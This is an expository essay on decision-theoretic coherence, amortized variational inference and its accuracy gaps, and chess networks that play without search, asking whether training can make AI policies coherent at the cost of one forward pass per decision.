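# Amortized inference and coherent behavior learned in training

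## What coherence asks of an agent, and the argument for learning it in training

In decision theory, an agent is coherent when its preferences, degrees of belief and plans fit together, so that it does not work against itself. A single choice or preference, such as tea over coffee, cannot be incoherent on its own, but it can conflict with others. An agent that secured coherence by calculation would therefore seem to need a lot of computation, since it would have to compare each new decision with the others it has made or might make.

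Amortization does the heavy computation during training, so that each later answer takes little. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation to a choice, and here the rule is usually a trained network. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, writes it as π(a | h), the probability of taking action a after a history h of everything the agent has observed and done. The *training distribution* is the set of situations met in training, with the frequency of each. A *forward pass* is one run of an input through the trained network. The question is whether the computation that coherence requires can be done once, during training, so that the policy then acts coherently with one forward pass per decision.

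### Preferences, probabilities and plans

An agent's preferences are coherent when they fit one utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified four conditions under which such a function exists. Levine states their theorem for preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The conditions are that the agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), its preferences never run in a cycle (transitivity), small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals (continuity), and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference between them (independence). If all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω)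 ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω), where the sums run over all outcomes ω.

An agent with cyclic preferences is open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it where it began but with less money. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a new professor who holds contract A (full professor, $5,000) and could have B (associate, $5,500) or C (assistant, $6,000). He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. He ends up with contract A again, having lost $60.

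A professor who sees the whole series coming would stop after the first swap and keep C. Gustafsson replies by reordering the offers. The professor holds A, and the dean first proposes that he pay a small fee to keep A and end the matter. If he refuses, the dean offers B, and if he refuses that, C. At the last offer he would take C over A, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between A less the fee and B, and he pays the fee, though he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

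Degrees of belief are coherent when they fit one joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of true and false among the propositions in question. The counterpart of the money pump for degrees of belief is the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes a statement S to degree 0.51 and also believes not-S to degree 0.51. It will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is false. The two tickets cost $1.02 together and exactly one of them pays $1, so the agent loses two cents whether S is true or false.

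In general, betting odds that break the axioms of probability always permit such a book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that odds which obey the axioms never do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry on these arguments cautions that the sure loss occurs only if someone places the bets. An incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may decline to bet.

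Choices over time are coherent when they serve one end. *Agency and Coherence*, an online essay, quotes an example of incoherence from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone trades five apples for an item on Monday, then on Tuesday trades the item for two oranges and the oranges for four apples. Each swap may look reasonable on its day, but together they leave him with one apple fewer. Beliefs can also be inconsistent over time. Many procedures for deciding step by step assume that a model's present beliefs agree with those it will hold after seeing more data. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) tested this assumption for choosing which data to collect next, and found that selection rules that should have agreed often picked different data. For policies, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) measures incoherence as the divergence between the distribution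 of actions the policy takes and the distribution implied by its own future returns, which is zero for a coherent policy.

A policy can have zero incoherence without getting the highest return. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* points out that a model that updates flawlessly from a mistaken picture of the world is perfectly coherent but may be badly wrong. Zero incoherence as a standard also rules out no behavior unless one specifies what the utility function may depend on, because otherwise some utility function fits any behavior.

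### Where the cost lies

A set of n options has n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples, and a triple is the smallest group that can contain a cycle. Ten options have 45 pairs and 120 triples. An eleventh adds 10 pairs and 45 triples, and the hundredth adds 99 pairs and 4,851 triples. So an agent that checks every new decision against all its earlier ones does more work each time.

Memory does not remove the problem. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another online essay, objects that an agent with cyclic preferences could remember its past trades and refuse the one that completes the cycle. It could, but it would have to consult a growing record of past trades before each new one.

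Probabilities are worse, because ten yes-or-no propositions have 1,024 combinations of truth values, and twenty have over a million. A reader's comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives a short proof that even recognizing a Dutch book is hard in general. Take n statements, each a conjunction of three simple claims or their negations, and offer a bet on each that costs 1 and pays n+1 if the statement is true. Someone who buys every bet pays n, and is certain to profit exactly when at least one of the statements must be true whatever the facts are. Deciding whether this condition holds is NP-hard, which means no known method avoids explosive growth in running time on the worst cases.

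Some sets of choices are easier to check than the worst case. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, relates the number of steps in an exact check to how densely the choices constrain one another. For n choices with d options each, the check takes roughly n·d^(w+1) steps, where w, the treewidth, is 1 if the choices form a chain and n−1 if every choice constrains every other. Ten yes-or-no choices therefore take about 40 steps if they form a chain and about 10,000 if they all constrain one another. An agent whose decisions barely constrain one another can check them as it goes, but long plans and large sets of beliefs are seldom so loosely connected.

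Levine calls the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback, and some theorists have relaxed the standard accordingly. In logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, a reasoner counts as sound if no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can win unlimited money from it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) turns a bounded test of this kind into a training objective for language models. The search for exploitable beliefs then happens during training and need not be repeated for each answer.

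### The argument in four premises

The case for learning coherence in training can be put as follows.

1. The costly work of relating choices to one another can be done before the choices arise.
2. Training does that work well on the situations it samples.
3. Satisfying the relations that were trained yields coherence of the whole.
4. What was learned carries over to rare situations and new combinations.

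Hence coherence costs no more than a forward pass per decision.

The conclusion is about the compute needed for one more decision. If training takes T units of compute and a forward pass takes f, then N decisions take T + N·f in total, or T/N + f each, and T/N shrinks as N grows. For inputs of a fixed size, f stays the same however many decisions the policy has made. Direct optimization, which works out each answer when the problem arises, does not use a fixed amount of compute per decision.

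Premise 1 is easy to believe in small cases. Someone who ranks ten job offers in a single list has settled all 45 comparisons in advance, and can use the list to answer any of them without contradicting himself. But the list doesn't cover an eleventh offer, whereas a network is supposed to give sensible answers even about options nobody ranked. The argument therefore needs premise 4, because otherwise the conclusion would hold only for situations that training had covered.

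The best-known support for premise 3 is a passage by Yudkowsky that *Agency and Coherence* reproduces. He draws an analogy to arithmetic. A person can carry out a long calculation, with many strands that separate and rejoin, and end with a true statement about numbers. The person never checks each line against all the numbers there are, because following a local rule at each step is enough to keep the whole calculation correct. He thinks an optimizer that trains an agent out of losing trades, like the one with apples and oranges, similarly makes the small parts of the agent consistent with their neighbors until the whole approximates a utility maximizer.

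The analogy with arithmetic is good, but it assumes a lot. The rules of arithmetic preserve truth exactly, so a calculation that follows them at every step cannot go wrong. A trained network satisfies its relations only approximately, and only the ones someone chose to train. Whether that is enough to make its overall behavior coherent is a mathematical question that the arithmetic case does not settle.

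### Selection pressure and what it can reach

Incoherence wastes reward, which is a separate reason to expect training to produce coherence even when nobody trains for it directly. *Agency and Coherence* makes this argument for evolution. It describes a population of replicators that each start with a random set of reflexes for turning one local situation into another. Some replicators turn the first situation into a second, the second into a third and the third back into the first, and so make no progress. Others reach a useful situation by a less certain route than one they could have taken. A few happen never to double back. If the situation they reach improves their chances of reproducing, selection spreads their reflexes, without any replicator calculating whether its reflexes are consistent.

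Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to raise a numerical reward, affects a policy in much the same way. If an episode has a limited number of steps, a policy that circles among three states uses up steps without earning reward. A policy that goes straight to the rewarded state scores higher, so training adjusts the weights to favor it.

Animals give mixed evidence on how far such a process gets. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017), male flies chose among a range of genetically uniform female lines. Their choices formed a single transitive order, and choosing by it brought them more offspring. Nematode worms were less consistent in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (2019). They preferred one chemical to another by about two to one when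 the third option was a neutral buffer. When a third chemical replaced the buffer, the preference reversed to about two to one the other way, although only about a tenth of the worms chose the third chemical. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) argues that some apparent lapses of this sort are not irrational, because an option's value depends on the animal's condition at the time. But the worm paper traces the reversal to the way the chemicals interact inside single sensory neurons, which looks more like a real inconsistency that evolution left in place.

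Evolution would not have favored removing it unless it reduced the worms' fitness, because selection acts on fitness, not on coherence as such. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025) makes this point about biased choices in primates. A coherent agent can even do worse than an incoherent one if it is slower. A reader's comment under *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that is always coherent and takes one unit of time per step with an agent that errs on 1% of steps and takes 0.99 units. The faster agent wins on average up to a depth of 68 steps, which is about where its chance of having made no errors falls to one half. If amortization works as claimed, it removes the coherent agent's disadvantage, because the coherent policy runs as fast as any other network of its size.

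The more serious limit is that the pressure to correct an inconsistency depends on how much it lowers average reward in training. In what the essay calls a world of dumb matter, situations arise at random, so an incoherent replicator is harmed only by the traps it happens to meet. Training is usually like this. Suppose a trap appears in one episode in a million and loses the agent 100 units of reward. Learning to avoid it raises the average reward by 0.0001. Correcting a flaw that loses one unit in one episode in ten raises the average by 0.1, a thousand times as much, so training will mostly correct that flaw. A trap that never appears in training has no effect on the reward.

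Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the motives of advanced AI, described the same limit in evolution in his 2007 talk *Self-Improving AI*. He said that humans behave very rationally in situations that arose often in their ancestral past but can be very irrational in new ones, because evolution repairs only the bugs that something is currently exploiting. *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep* (2014) gives the example of the strong human taste for fat and sugar, which outlasted the scarcity that made it useful.

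In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace says the threat of loss will change an agent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to matter, the prospect of loss moves the agent to become coherent, and the agent can alter its own preferences. She concludes that a pressure toward coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter. In training, an optimizer outside the policy changes the weights, so the policy doesn't need to detect the inconsistency or be motivated to fix it. The size of the realistic loss still matters, and the training distribution determines it.

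Opponents can bring more traps into that distribution. Once some agents in a population are coherent, they can find and exploit the others' inconsistencies, and *Agency and Coherence* predicts much stronger pressure there than in the solitary worlds where most models train. However, Omohundro (2009) observed in *AGI-08 Talk* that competitors in both markets and evolution put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. He expected a self-improving AI to examine its own structure for every possible vulnerability, if that did not take too many resources. An agent that did so would again have to spend computation working out how to be coherent.

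## Amortized inference: training a network to answer in one pass

Premise 1, that most of the computation can be done before the questions arrive, is clearest in statistics, where the problem is to decide what to believe about something hidden after seeing some evidence. Bayes' rule gives the coherent answer, but calculating it can take a lot of computation, and new evidence requires a new calculation. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) defines amortized inference as using inferences from past computations to support future ones. In practice, this usually means training a network to take in the evidence and return the belief.

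### Why each observation needs its own calculation

Let x be the observation and z the hidden quantity. A model supplies the prior p(z), which is the probability of each z before any evidence, and the likelihood p(x | z), which is the probability of the evidence for each z. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x)

where p(x) is the sum of p(z) p(x | z) over every possible z. Suppose an illness affects 20% of patients, and a test comes out positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The probability of being ill and testing positive is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability of being healthy and testing positive is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. So p(x) is 0.32, and a patient who tests positive is ill with probability 0.5.

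The sum here has two terms, and each additional hidden yes-or-no fact doubles that number. When z is continuous, the sum becomes an integral that often has no exact formula. The sum or integral must also be computed again for each patient with different results.

Variational inference turns this calculation into an optimization problem, as the review *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022) explains. One picks a family of manageable distributions, such as Gaussians (bell curves), and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p(z | x)), the average of log [q(z) / p(z | x)] over values of z drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

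The difficulty is that this divergence contains the unknown posterior. A short derivation gets around it. Since p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x) for any z,

log p(x) = log [p(x, z) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z | x)].

The left side does not depend on z, so averaging both sides over q leaves it unchanged:

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + KL(q ‖ p(z | x)).

The first term on the right is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. It equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence, which is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). For a given model and observation, log p(x) is fixed, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The only model term in the ELBO is p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z), which the model defines directly.

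In the medical example, log p(x) is ln 0.32, or −1.139. A guess that the patient is ill with probability 0.7 has an ELBO of −1.222. The shortfall from log p(x), about 0.082, is the KL divergence between the guess and the true posterior. A guess of 0.5 has an ELBO of −1.139 and no shortfall.

### One network for all observations

Direct optimization repeats this search for every x. *Pseudo-Encoded Stochastic Variational Inference* (Zadeh, Hessner and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 1,826.1 gradient steps in experiments on four datasets. Each step adjusts q slightly and can't start until the previous one finishes.

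The amortized method trains a network, the *encoder*, that takes x and outputs the parameters of q, such as a mean and a variance. The resulting distribution is written q(z | x). Training adjusts the encoder's weights to raise the average ELBO over the training observations. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes this as a change from optimization to regression, since the encoder learns to predict from x the parameters a separate search would have found. After training, inference for a new x needs only a forward pass.

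Whether this saves anything depends on the number of queries. The network's total cost for N queries is again T + N·f. If direct optimization costs d per query, the two methods cost the same when N·d = T + N·f, which gives

N = T / (d − f).

With T = 1,000,000, d = 100 and f = 1, the break-even point is about 10,100 queries. At 1,000 queries the network has used ten times as much compute as direct optimization (1,001,000 against 100,000), and at 100,000 queries about a ninth as much (1,100,000 against 10,000,000). If the model changes, for example because a new test has a different error rate, the encoder needs more training and the count of queries toward break-even restarts at zero.

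Training an encoder is sometimes faster than fitting each observation separately, even if the encoder is used only on its training data. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated observations from a simple linear model, and the encoder converged in about a tenth of the time. For a neural-network model of 10,000 clothing images, it saved only about 25% of the time because each training step took longer with the encoder.

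Using a fixed amount of computation per query also means that a hard case gets no more than an easy one. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out in *Going in circles is the way forward* that the architecture of a feedforward network sets the number of transformations between input and output. A recurrent network, which feeds its outputs back in, can run for longer on a difficult image.

### From the Helmholtz machine to human reasoning

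Encoders go back at least to the Helmholtz machine, which Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 1995. It pairs an encoder with a *decoder*, a network that generates observations from hidden causes. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (Zhang, Hayes and Barber, 2022) describes the wake-sleep algorithm that trains such a pair. In the wake phase, the decoder learns from real data. In the sleep phase, the decoder generates artificial observations from values of z drawn from the prior, and the encoder learns to recover the z behind each one, which is already known because the decoder started from it. The two phases minimize different divergences, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

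The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, trains both networks together on real data to raise the same ELBO. Most measurements of what amortization loses come from this model.

Gershman and Goodman (2014) applied the idea to psychology in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*. Standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. Gershman and Goodman thought people instead store partial results and use them to build later answers.

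In one experiment, 146 people were told about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general defects with probability 0.5, and any other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior does and 0.3 if not. A simple question was about an officer in the middle of the hierarchy, given what his two subordinates had done. A harder one was about the general, given what the same two subordinates and one more officer had done. Half the participants got the simple question first.

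For each person, Gershman and Goodman used Bayes' rule to calculate, from the answer to the simple question, what the answer to the harder one should be. This prediction correlated with the actual answer when the simple question came first (r = 0.28), but not when it came second (r = −0.11, not significantly different from zero). In a second experiment, with 134 people, participants also answered the harder question faster when the simple one came first. The correlation of 0.28 is modest, but it suggests that reuse made the later answer more consistent with the earlier one, in addition to saving time.

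### Three ways to lose accuracy

An encoder's answer can differ from the true posterior because the chosen family doesn't contain the posterior, and then even the best member of the family misses it. This loss is the *approximation gap*. The encoder may also fail to output the best member for a given x, because one set of weights has to serve every input. This is the *amortization gap*. If L[q] is the ELBO of the encoder's answer and L[q*] that of the best member of the family, the two add up to the whole shortfall:

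log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps on training images. After training a variational autoencoder, they discarded the encoder's answers for a sample of images and searched for the best Gaussian for each image separately. They repeated the measurement on two of the datasets with a larger encoder. The figures are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm.

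| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Simplified color photographs (3-bit CIFAR) | 14.75 | 37.47 | – |

Amortization accounts for about half of the total loss on digits and over 70% on photographs. Using a richer family than Gaussians cut the approximation gap on photographs to 1.60, but the amortization gap was then 42.12. Cremer and colleagues found that this is partly because the decoder adapts during training so that its posteriors fit the chosen family. That shrinks the approximation gap, so most of the error comes from the encoder. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 200 units for digits and clothing, so the gap sizes do not carry over to other models.

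Both gaps exist even on the training data. The encoder can do even worse on new inputs, and Zhang and colleagues measured this *generalization gap*. They froze a trained decoder and compared its ordinary encoder with one trained on the test images, which isn't possible in real use. The test score got worse during training with the ordinary encoder but barely changed with the specially trained one, so most of the overfitting was in the encoder.

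They then tried a remedy that doesn't need the test images, training the encoder on an equal mixture of real images and images generated by the decoder. Scores on new images, in bits per dimension (lower is better), improved from 0.200 to 0.187 for black-and-white digits, from 1.543 to 1.513 for gray digits and from 4.592 to 4.572 for color photographs. A digit has 784 pixels, so the first improvement amounts to about 10 bits, or 7 nats, per image. The original encoder was therefore losing at least 7 nats on each new digit, more than twice the sum of the two training gaps for digits in the table, though the networks were not the same.

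### Whether a more flexible encoder helps

Judging by the table, a simple remedy is a larger encoder, which works on training images but can overfit them. On clothing images held out from training, Cremer and colleagues found that the larger encoder gave a clearly lower ELBO than a smaller encoder with a richer family of distributions, although the two models described the data about equally well.

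In *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), Shu, Bui and colleagues deliberately restricted the encoder by adding random noise to its inputs during training, which forces it to give similar answers for similar observations. On test data, this reduced the total gap between log p(x) and the ELBO from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for MNIST digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 for a set of silhouettes. For OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56.

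Zhang and colleagues tested their mixture of real and generated images against this noise method. The mixture did better on all three datasets, narrowly on gray digits (1.513 against 1.515 for the best noise level) and more clearly on photographs (4.572 against 4.591). Adding large amounts of noise gave worse results than adding none.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A flexible encoder fits the training inputs better but overfits when there are too few of them. A decoder can generate any number of extra inputs, so the encoder can stay flexible. But the generated images have to resemble real ones, and Zhang and colleagues mixed in real images because even a well-trained decoder's output was not always close enough. For a policy that must act in new situations, the relevant results are those on held-out data, because an encoder can have a low training loss and still do poorly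 on new inputs.

### When one network can match separate fitting

An encoder can match the results of fitting each observation separately only if some function maps each observation to its own best answer. If no such function exists, more data or capacity won't help. Margossian and Blei work out when one exists, and show that the distributions an encoder can produce are always a strict subset of those available to separate fitting. For example, if two observations in a dataset are identical, the encoder must give them the same answer, whereas separate fitting can give them different ones.

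For most purposes, such a function exists only in what they call simple hierarchical models, where each observation has its own hidden cause and the cases are linked only through parameters they all share. For example, patients with unrelated illnesses might take the same test, whose error rate is unknown. Each patient's result gives information about the error rate and so affects everyone else's diagnosis, but it does so in the same way for everyone, so two patients with the same result should get the same diagnosis.

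In the linear example, the best estimate of each hidden cause is τ(xₙ − x̄)/(σ² + τ²), where x̄ is the average of the observations, σ² is the noise variance and τ is the effect of the hidden cause on the observation. An encoder needs to learn three numbers to reproduce the separate fits exactly, however many observations there are.

The result changes when the hidden causes affect one another. In a hidden Markov model, each hidden state depends on the one before, as when a patient's condition today depends on yesterday's. The correct diagnosis for the same reading can then differ between two days because the readings on the surrounding days differ. In general, no encoder given less than the whole series can match separate fitting, however large the encoder is. Gaussian processes, which model quantities that vary together over time or space, have the same problem.

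In a series with shorter-range links, each hidden cause depended on the previous observation. An encoder that received the current and previous observations matched separate fitting with hidden layers only four units wide, while one that received only the current observation did not, even with layers twenty units wide. Incomplete inputs are common in practice, and *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) lists published sequence models whose encoders receive only part of the data.

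Choices that must fit together are more like the hidden Markov model than the unrelated patients. A policy π(a | h) receives the whole history h, so a function that gives the right answer may well exist. But h grows with every step, so each forward pass takes more compute than the last. The policy also has to learn a function of whole histories, which is much harder than learning a function of single observations.

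### Overconfident answers

An encoder returns a distribution for any input, but that distribution can imply far too much confidence. Suppose that under the true posterior two quantities each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, but the family contains only distributions in which they are independent. The member with the highest ELBO has the right means but gives each quantity a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Its 95% interval for either quantity contains the true value only about 61% of the time.

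The error comes from the direction of the KL divergence, which averages over values drawn from q. The divergence increases sharply when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, and much less when q leaves out regions where the posterior has some, so minimizing it favors a narrow q. In this example the divergence is only 0.83 nats, less than any gap in the table above, although those gaps are spread over 50 hidden dimensions rather than two.

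This overconfidence would remain even if the encoder always found the best member of the family, and amortization can make it worse. Cremer and colleagues plotted the posteriors of a small model of handwritten digits. For one digit, the encoder's distribution barely overlapped with the true posterior, though a separate search over the same family had found a much better fit. The encoder's output doesn't show when this has happened. Margossian and Blei suggest running a few steps of separate fitting from the encoder's answer to see whether the ELBO rises. This check again requires computation for each individual case, as semi-amortized inference does routinely, and in difficult problems a few steps may not be enough to reveal an error.

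### Errors that follow the frequency of questions

Averaging over training inputs also determines which questions an encoder gets wrong. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some experiments (base rate neglect) and too little weight to new evidence in others (conservatism).

Their theory is that the brain has a recognition model that maps questions to probabilities, much as an encoder does. Its capacity is limited, and learning brings its answers as close as possible to the true posterior on average, so it becomes more accurate on common questions than on rare ones. If most of the questions a person meets have a prior near one half, a rule that ignores the prior makes small errors on average. But for the illness that affects 20% of patients, the same rule gives a probability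 of 0.8 after a positive test, when the right answer is 0.5.

If the theory is right, changing the mix of questions should change the error. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this and produced either kind of underreaction by varying which questions people saw. This is better evidence than a fit to old data, though it does not establish that the brain works this way in detail. The same reasoning applies to any network with limited capacity that is trained to minimize an average loss, and it explains why rare traps go uncorrected in reinforcement learning.

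### Separate passes need not agree

True posteriors are coherent because they all come from one joint distribution, so an encoder that reproduced them exactly would be coherent too. A real encoder has errors, and the training objective scores its answer to each input separately. No term in the objective compares the belief after one piece of evidence, q(z | x₁), with the belief after two, q(z | x₁, x₂), although Bayes' rule determines the second from the first and the likelihoods.

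In the patient example, the probability of illness is 0.5 after one positive test. A second, independent test of the same kind should raise it to 0.8 if positive and lower it to 0.2 if negative. An encoder might correctly return 0.5 after the first test and 0.2 after a positive and a negative, but return 0.7 after two positives. That single error of 0.1 would barely change the average loss.

This is enough for a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. After the first positive test, the chance that the second is positive is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. An agent that trades at these probabilities will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient is ill, and will also accept an even bet of 25 cents that the second test will be negative. If the test is positive, the agent gains 20 cents by selling the ticket for 70 but loses the 25-cent bet, for a net loss of 5 cents.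 If the test is negative, the agent wins 25 cents on the bet but loses 30 by selling the ticket for 20, which is also a net loss of 5 cents.

In Gershman and Goodman's experiment, people who met the simple question first seem to have used their answer to it to work out the second, which gave them some protection against inconsistent answers. An encoder, by contrast, computes each answer from scratch in a separate pass. To make the answers consistent, training must either make every pass exact or compare the passes with one another, as losses built on Bayes' rule do.

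## Learned planning: chess without search

An encoder processes each input separately, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. In chess, a mistake can affect the rest of the game, often forty moves long, because each move creates the position the player faces next. Strong programs usually choose each move by *search*. They play through possible continuations, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and pick the move that does best against good replies. A network that plays well without search would be evidence for premise 1 in a task that seems to need planning.

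### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, extends the idea of amortization from beliefs to actions. For each situation s, a direct optimizer computes

a(s) = argmax_a U(s, a),

the action with the highest utility U, from scratch. Monte Carlo tree search is a typical method. It builds a tree of possible moves from the current position and can extend the tree for as long as time allows. An amortized optimizer starts from a dataset of situations paired with good actions a*. Training looks for the weights φ that minimize the average loss E[L(a*, f_φ(s))], where f_φ(s) is the network's answer.

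With unlimited compute, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one finds the best prediction of the solution its dataset would contain. If the data come from people who couldn't solve the problem, more compute doesn't help the amortized optimizer. Millidge concludes that an amortized agent's abilities on new inputs depend entirely on how its network generalizes, and he doubts that current networks generalize very far from their training data. An amortized chess player also has to train on millions of games, whereas a tree search needs only the rules and a lot of compute.

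He thinks advanced systems will probably combine the two methods and rely mostly on amortization, though he says he is highly uncertain. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already combine them. A network picks out promising moves and estimates the value of positions, so the search can skip most of the game tree. People seem to do something similar, acting from habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they can concentrate.

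A network described as an amortized optimizer might still search internally. Millidge raises the possibility that training could produce this, but he thinks a fixed number of layers and the lack of branching make it difficult. A reader replies in a comment under the post that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that feedforward networks are varied enough that some may contain one.

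Some evidence for this reply comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the *policy network*, which gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing its internal values for a single square with those from the changed position.

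The network's choice of first move depended heavily on the square where the player's *following* move would land. Replacing that square's values in a middle layer with those from the changed position reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square averaged a reduction of only 0.55. A simple probe could predict the following move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, but the extent varied greatly with the position.

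Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so their result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position. The network's 15 layers also limit how much it can examine. Millidge's claim about generalization still holds, but the network may generalize using a procedure for considering future moves as well as a store of learned responses.

### Training on Stockfish's evaluations

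Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of whether a network can learn to reproduce the results of a search algorithm, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position and estimated the chance of winning after that move, which produced 15.3 billion labels.

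The largest network had 270 million parameters. It received a position and a move and learned to predict Stockfish's label, a win probability placed in one of 128 equal bins between 0% and 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each decision takes about 30 forward passes. The program doesn't explore continuations, and the number of passes doesn't grow as the game goes on.

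In blitz games, which last a few minutes, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 400 higher than an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where it had to find every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

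Its rating against other programs on Lichess, however, was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons: humans resign lost games that programs play to the end; humans and programs seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling such networks grandmasters because the ratings come from online blitz or from games between programs, and nobody has tested the networks at slow, classical time controls.

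Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from the training data, so a common opening position counted no more than a rare one. When they trained a small network on positions at their natural frequency instead, its puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. They think the more varied positions helped. So a designer can counter some of the bias toward common cases by changing the training data, at least when the rare cases are already in it.

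The results on Fischer random chess fit Millidge's warning about new inputs. This variant keeps the rules for moving pieces but starts the back-rank pieces in a random order. The smallest network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 in ordinary blitz and 1539 in the variant. Lichess rates the variant separately, so the 515-point difference is only a rough measure of how much weaker the network played.

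### The same networks with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included Leela and AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Both have a policy network and a *value network*, which estimates the game's result from a position. The value network can play without search by evaluating the position after each legal move. The versions that used search ran 400 simulations per move. The times below are averages from a separate test on 1,000 opening positions.

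| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1992 | 82.0% | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| 270-million-parameter network | No | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Leela, policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 ms |
| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
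| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |

Search adds 440 Elo points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. A player with a 440-point lead would be expected to score about 93% in a match. The difference looks smaller on puzzles, where the 270-million-parameter network nearly equals AlphaZero with search, but in games the network is 171 Elo points weaker.

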